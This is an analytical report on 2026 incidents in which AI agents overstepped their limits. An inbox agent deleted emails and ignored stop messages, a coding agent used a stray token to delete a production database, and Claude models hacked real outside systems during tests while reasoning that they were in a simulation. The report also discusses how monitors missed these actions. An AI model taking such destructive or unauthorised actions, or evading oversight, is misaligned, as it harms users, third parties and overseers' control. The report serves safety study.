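Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the agent OpenClaw to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

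Yue had asked the agent only for suggestions, but its access to the mailbox also let it delete emails. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction. If she is right, weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox could not have revealed the problem, because that inbox never filled the model's memory.

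Yue's explanation fits how agents work, but nobody has confirmed it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that the public record includes no session logs, full transcript or investigation by OpenClaw's developers. It also reports that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, so a competing instruction may have contributed.

Yue's screenshot shows the messages she sent from her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She then ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed its processes by hand, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

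Yue could read each command as the agent ran it, and she understood within about a minute of her first message that it was doing something she didn't want, but she had no way to steer it from where she was. CoClaw notes that OpenClaw's documentation describes plain-language stop commands such as "stop". Without logs, it's impossible to tell whether her messages reached the model late, arrived in a form the software didn't recognise, or had no effect for some other reason. Yan cites the case as an example of intervention that may come too late once an agent is running.

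Yue herself was the one harmed. She didn't mention in her posts whether she got the messages back. The agent later acknowledged that it had violated her instruction and apologised.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live copy its customers depend on. The founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which addresses other companies that might connect agents to their systems.

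The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When some login details didn't match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway didn't restrict tokens to particular operations, so it could also delete storage.

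The volume had the same name in staging and production, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which is based partly on an interview with Crane. One request deleted the production volume and its backups because Railway stored them in the same place.

This took nine seconds. Crane was watching at his computer, but by the time text messages about systems going down alerted him to the problem, it was too late to stop it. Within ten minutes he had contacted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

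The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Many reports rely on Crane's post, which was written before Railway recovered the data. Railway restored it from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery by 30 April. The lasting harm was therefore several days of disruption and emergency work, much of it for small firms that had no part in the decisions.

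#### What each party says

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. PocketOS was using one of the most expensive models, with written safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Railway's system deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation. Railway also gave no warning about how much the token could do, and what it called a backup was deleted along with the original.

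Railway replies that its interface worked as it always had. Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog that automated scripts rely on requests with a valid token running immediately, and that the agent got the same response a script would have. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but deletion requests sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to software requests. Tom's Hardware reads the post as an apparent admission of some culpability.

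**Cursor and Anthropic** don't seem to have published accounts of their own.

Outsiders have put some of the blame on PocketOS. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because he didn't know what the token could do. The criticism on Railway's forum is more precise. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked about the company's plans, and another user answered that customers should be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

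When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with what he calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Agents' accounts of their own work are weak evidence of why they acted. This one is better evidence of the rules in force, which Crane could compare with his own settings. The rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, meaning those that change the history of a program's code. Deleting a storage volume clearly goes against the spirit of that rule, but the wording doesn't cover it.

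#### Weighing the shares

Nearly all of the failures were necessary for the loss, so it doesn't help much to ask whose failure caused it. The database would have survived if the agent had asked first or if the token had worked only for domains. With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the deletion that afternoon. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited PocketOS's loss to a few hours of bookings.

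The agent's act was the clearest case of overreach because it went beyond the task, used a credential meant for something else, and took an irreversible step based on a guess. Software can't be held responsible for this, so the agent's share of the responsibility belongs to Cursor and Anthropic. Nothing published so far shows how to divide it between them.

Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so PocketOS has a weak excuse for how it handled them. It has a better excuse for the token, because nobody had explained what it allowed.

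Railway's share of the responsibility looks largest under Kolt's test of who could most easily have prevented the harm. It could protect every customer at once, and it had already built the necessary delay for deletions made through its website. It also knew that deletions requested by software were immediate and permanent, since an employee explained this in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. The argument that scripts depended on immediate deletion isn't very strong, since a script can continue running while Railway keeps the data for 48 hours.

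Railway's documentation also describes a command for deleting files that will not run when an AI agent invokes it. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, this limit is enforced, but only in the command-line tool. The agent at PocketOS sent its request straight to Railway's servers, so the limit would not have stopped it. The servers apply the delay no matter who sends the request.

### Claude models outside their test environments, 2026

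*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents where Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments.

The models' task was to find the text. Anthropic told them in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It also didn't tell them which systems were in scope. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

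- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. It then used a security company's credentials to get into that company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted at least one user's account. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
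- **An internal research model** lost its target when the environment shut it down on schedule, went looking for it, and broke into the system of an unrelated organisation.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The command for aborting didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into a third party's system.

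Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but the models still acted before anyone responded, because nobody was following the runs closely enough to notice. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test, and halted its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

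#### How the models treated evidence that the targets were real

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the original run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning in only 1% of cases. Early on, the model noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

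The false briefing explains how this started but not why it continued. When Anthropic replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote more often that it might be real, but still went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that a host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

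Reminders of the scope quickly became less effective. Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to the systems it named, and the model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of its own work. Unlike Yue's instruction, which may have disappeared from the text altogether, this message was still there after those three turns.

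Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it acted against the company about two-thirds of the time, and more proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero. The operator could have prevented the harm in this model's case by stating what the model was allowed to do.

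Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these replays. They begin partway through a run in which the model has often already misbehaved, and other models grade the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

#### Anthropic's judgment

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and was encouraged that the research model had stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. In September it withdrew much of this assessment. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned because the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue and because it pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it backed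 off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

The company still considers the incidents serious instances of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. It attributes part of the problem to its own decision to leave out some exercises while training Mythos 5 that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible. It left them out partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and now calls the decision a mistake.

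Outside readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic investigated its own models and holds nearly all the transcripts. But it published one transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. The revision also adds to Anthropic's credibility, since the September account is more critical of the company than the July one.

The records were complete, but they could mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic ran a monitoring system over the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This supports the design of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which isn't given the agent's comments. That reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's,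 perhaps because its run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

### The four cases compared

"Failed first" in the table means the earliest failure whose prevention would have avoided the harm or cut it short. Permissions were wider than the mandate in every case, but they weren't always what failed first.

| Case | How long it ran | What failed first | What failed next | Control that would have limited the harm |
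|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Legibility: warnings went to people who didn't read them | Steering: no rule for disconnecting | A cap on the firm's total position that blocks further orders |
| Inbox | At least 3 minutes | Mandate: the instruction apparently dropped out of the prompt | Steering: messages from the phone had no effect | Access that allows reading and labelling but not deleting |
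| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Permission: a token for web domains could delete storage | Steering: no time to act | A delay before deletion, or a token limited to domains |
| Claude models | 10 to 34 hours per run | Mandate: a false briefing and no stated scope | Legibility: nobody examined the runs for months | A test network with no route to the internet |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was also a permission failure, and the same misconfiguration made the briefing false. One could classify the PocketOS case by the agent's choice to delete something, but a token with narrower permissions would have made that choice harmless.

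The timing model suggests that reacting faster would have achieved little. Assuming its losses grew evenly, Knight would still have lost about $100 million even if it had stopped the router after ten minutes instead of 45. At PocketOS, a person would have had to notice, decide and act within nine seconds. Yue might have saved some of her emails with a stop button on her phone, but she wouldn't have needed one if the agent had lacked permission to delete. In the Anthropic tests, by contrast, someone checking the runs once an hour could have prevented most of the damage.

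The controls in the last column also have drawbacks that don't show up in accounts of accidents. For example, Yue would have had to delete the agreed messages herself. A sealed network makes a hacking test less realistic, and Anthropic notes that evaluators have to weigh this.

### What the cases can't show about frequency

All four cases are known because someone had a reason to publish them. A regulator was enforcing a rule, Crane wanted to warn other customers, and Anthropic investigated after a competitor's disclosure. Yue's story spread partly because of her job. If a less prominent user had lost 200 emails, they would probably have written a forum post about it at most.

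These cases leave out accidents that nobody noticed and those that a control prevented. If Railway had introduced its delay a month earlier, Crane would have restored the volume and had little to report. Crane lists other reports of Cursor agents destroying files, which shows that PocketOS wasn't unique, but neither that list nor the Reddit posts give a failure rate.

Only Anthropic provides anything like a count of all the runs, and the rate of intrusions depends on which runs are included. The first review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and brought the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking an unreachable target. Neither count includes an incident that AISI reported in August,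 which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic hasn't published the number of runs in which a model had both an open connection and a task it couldn't complete, which is needed to estimate how often models behave this way under those conditions.
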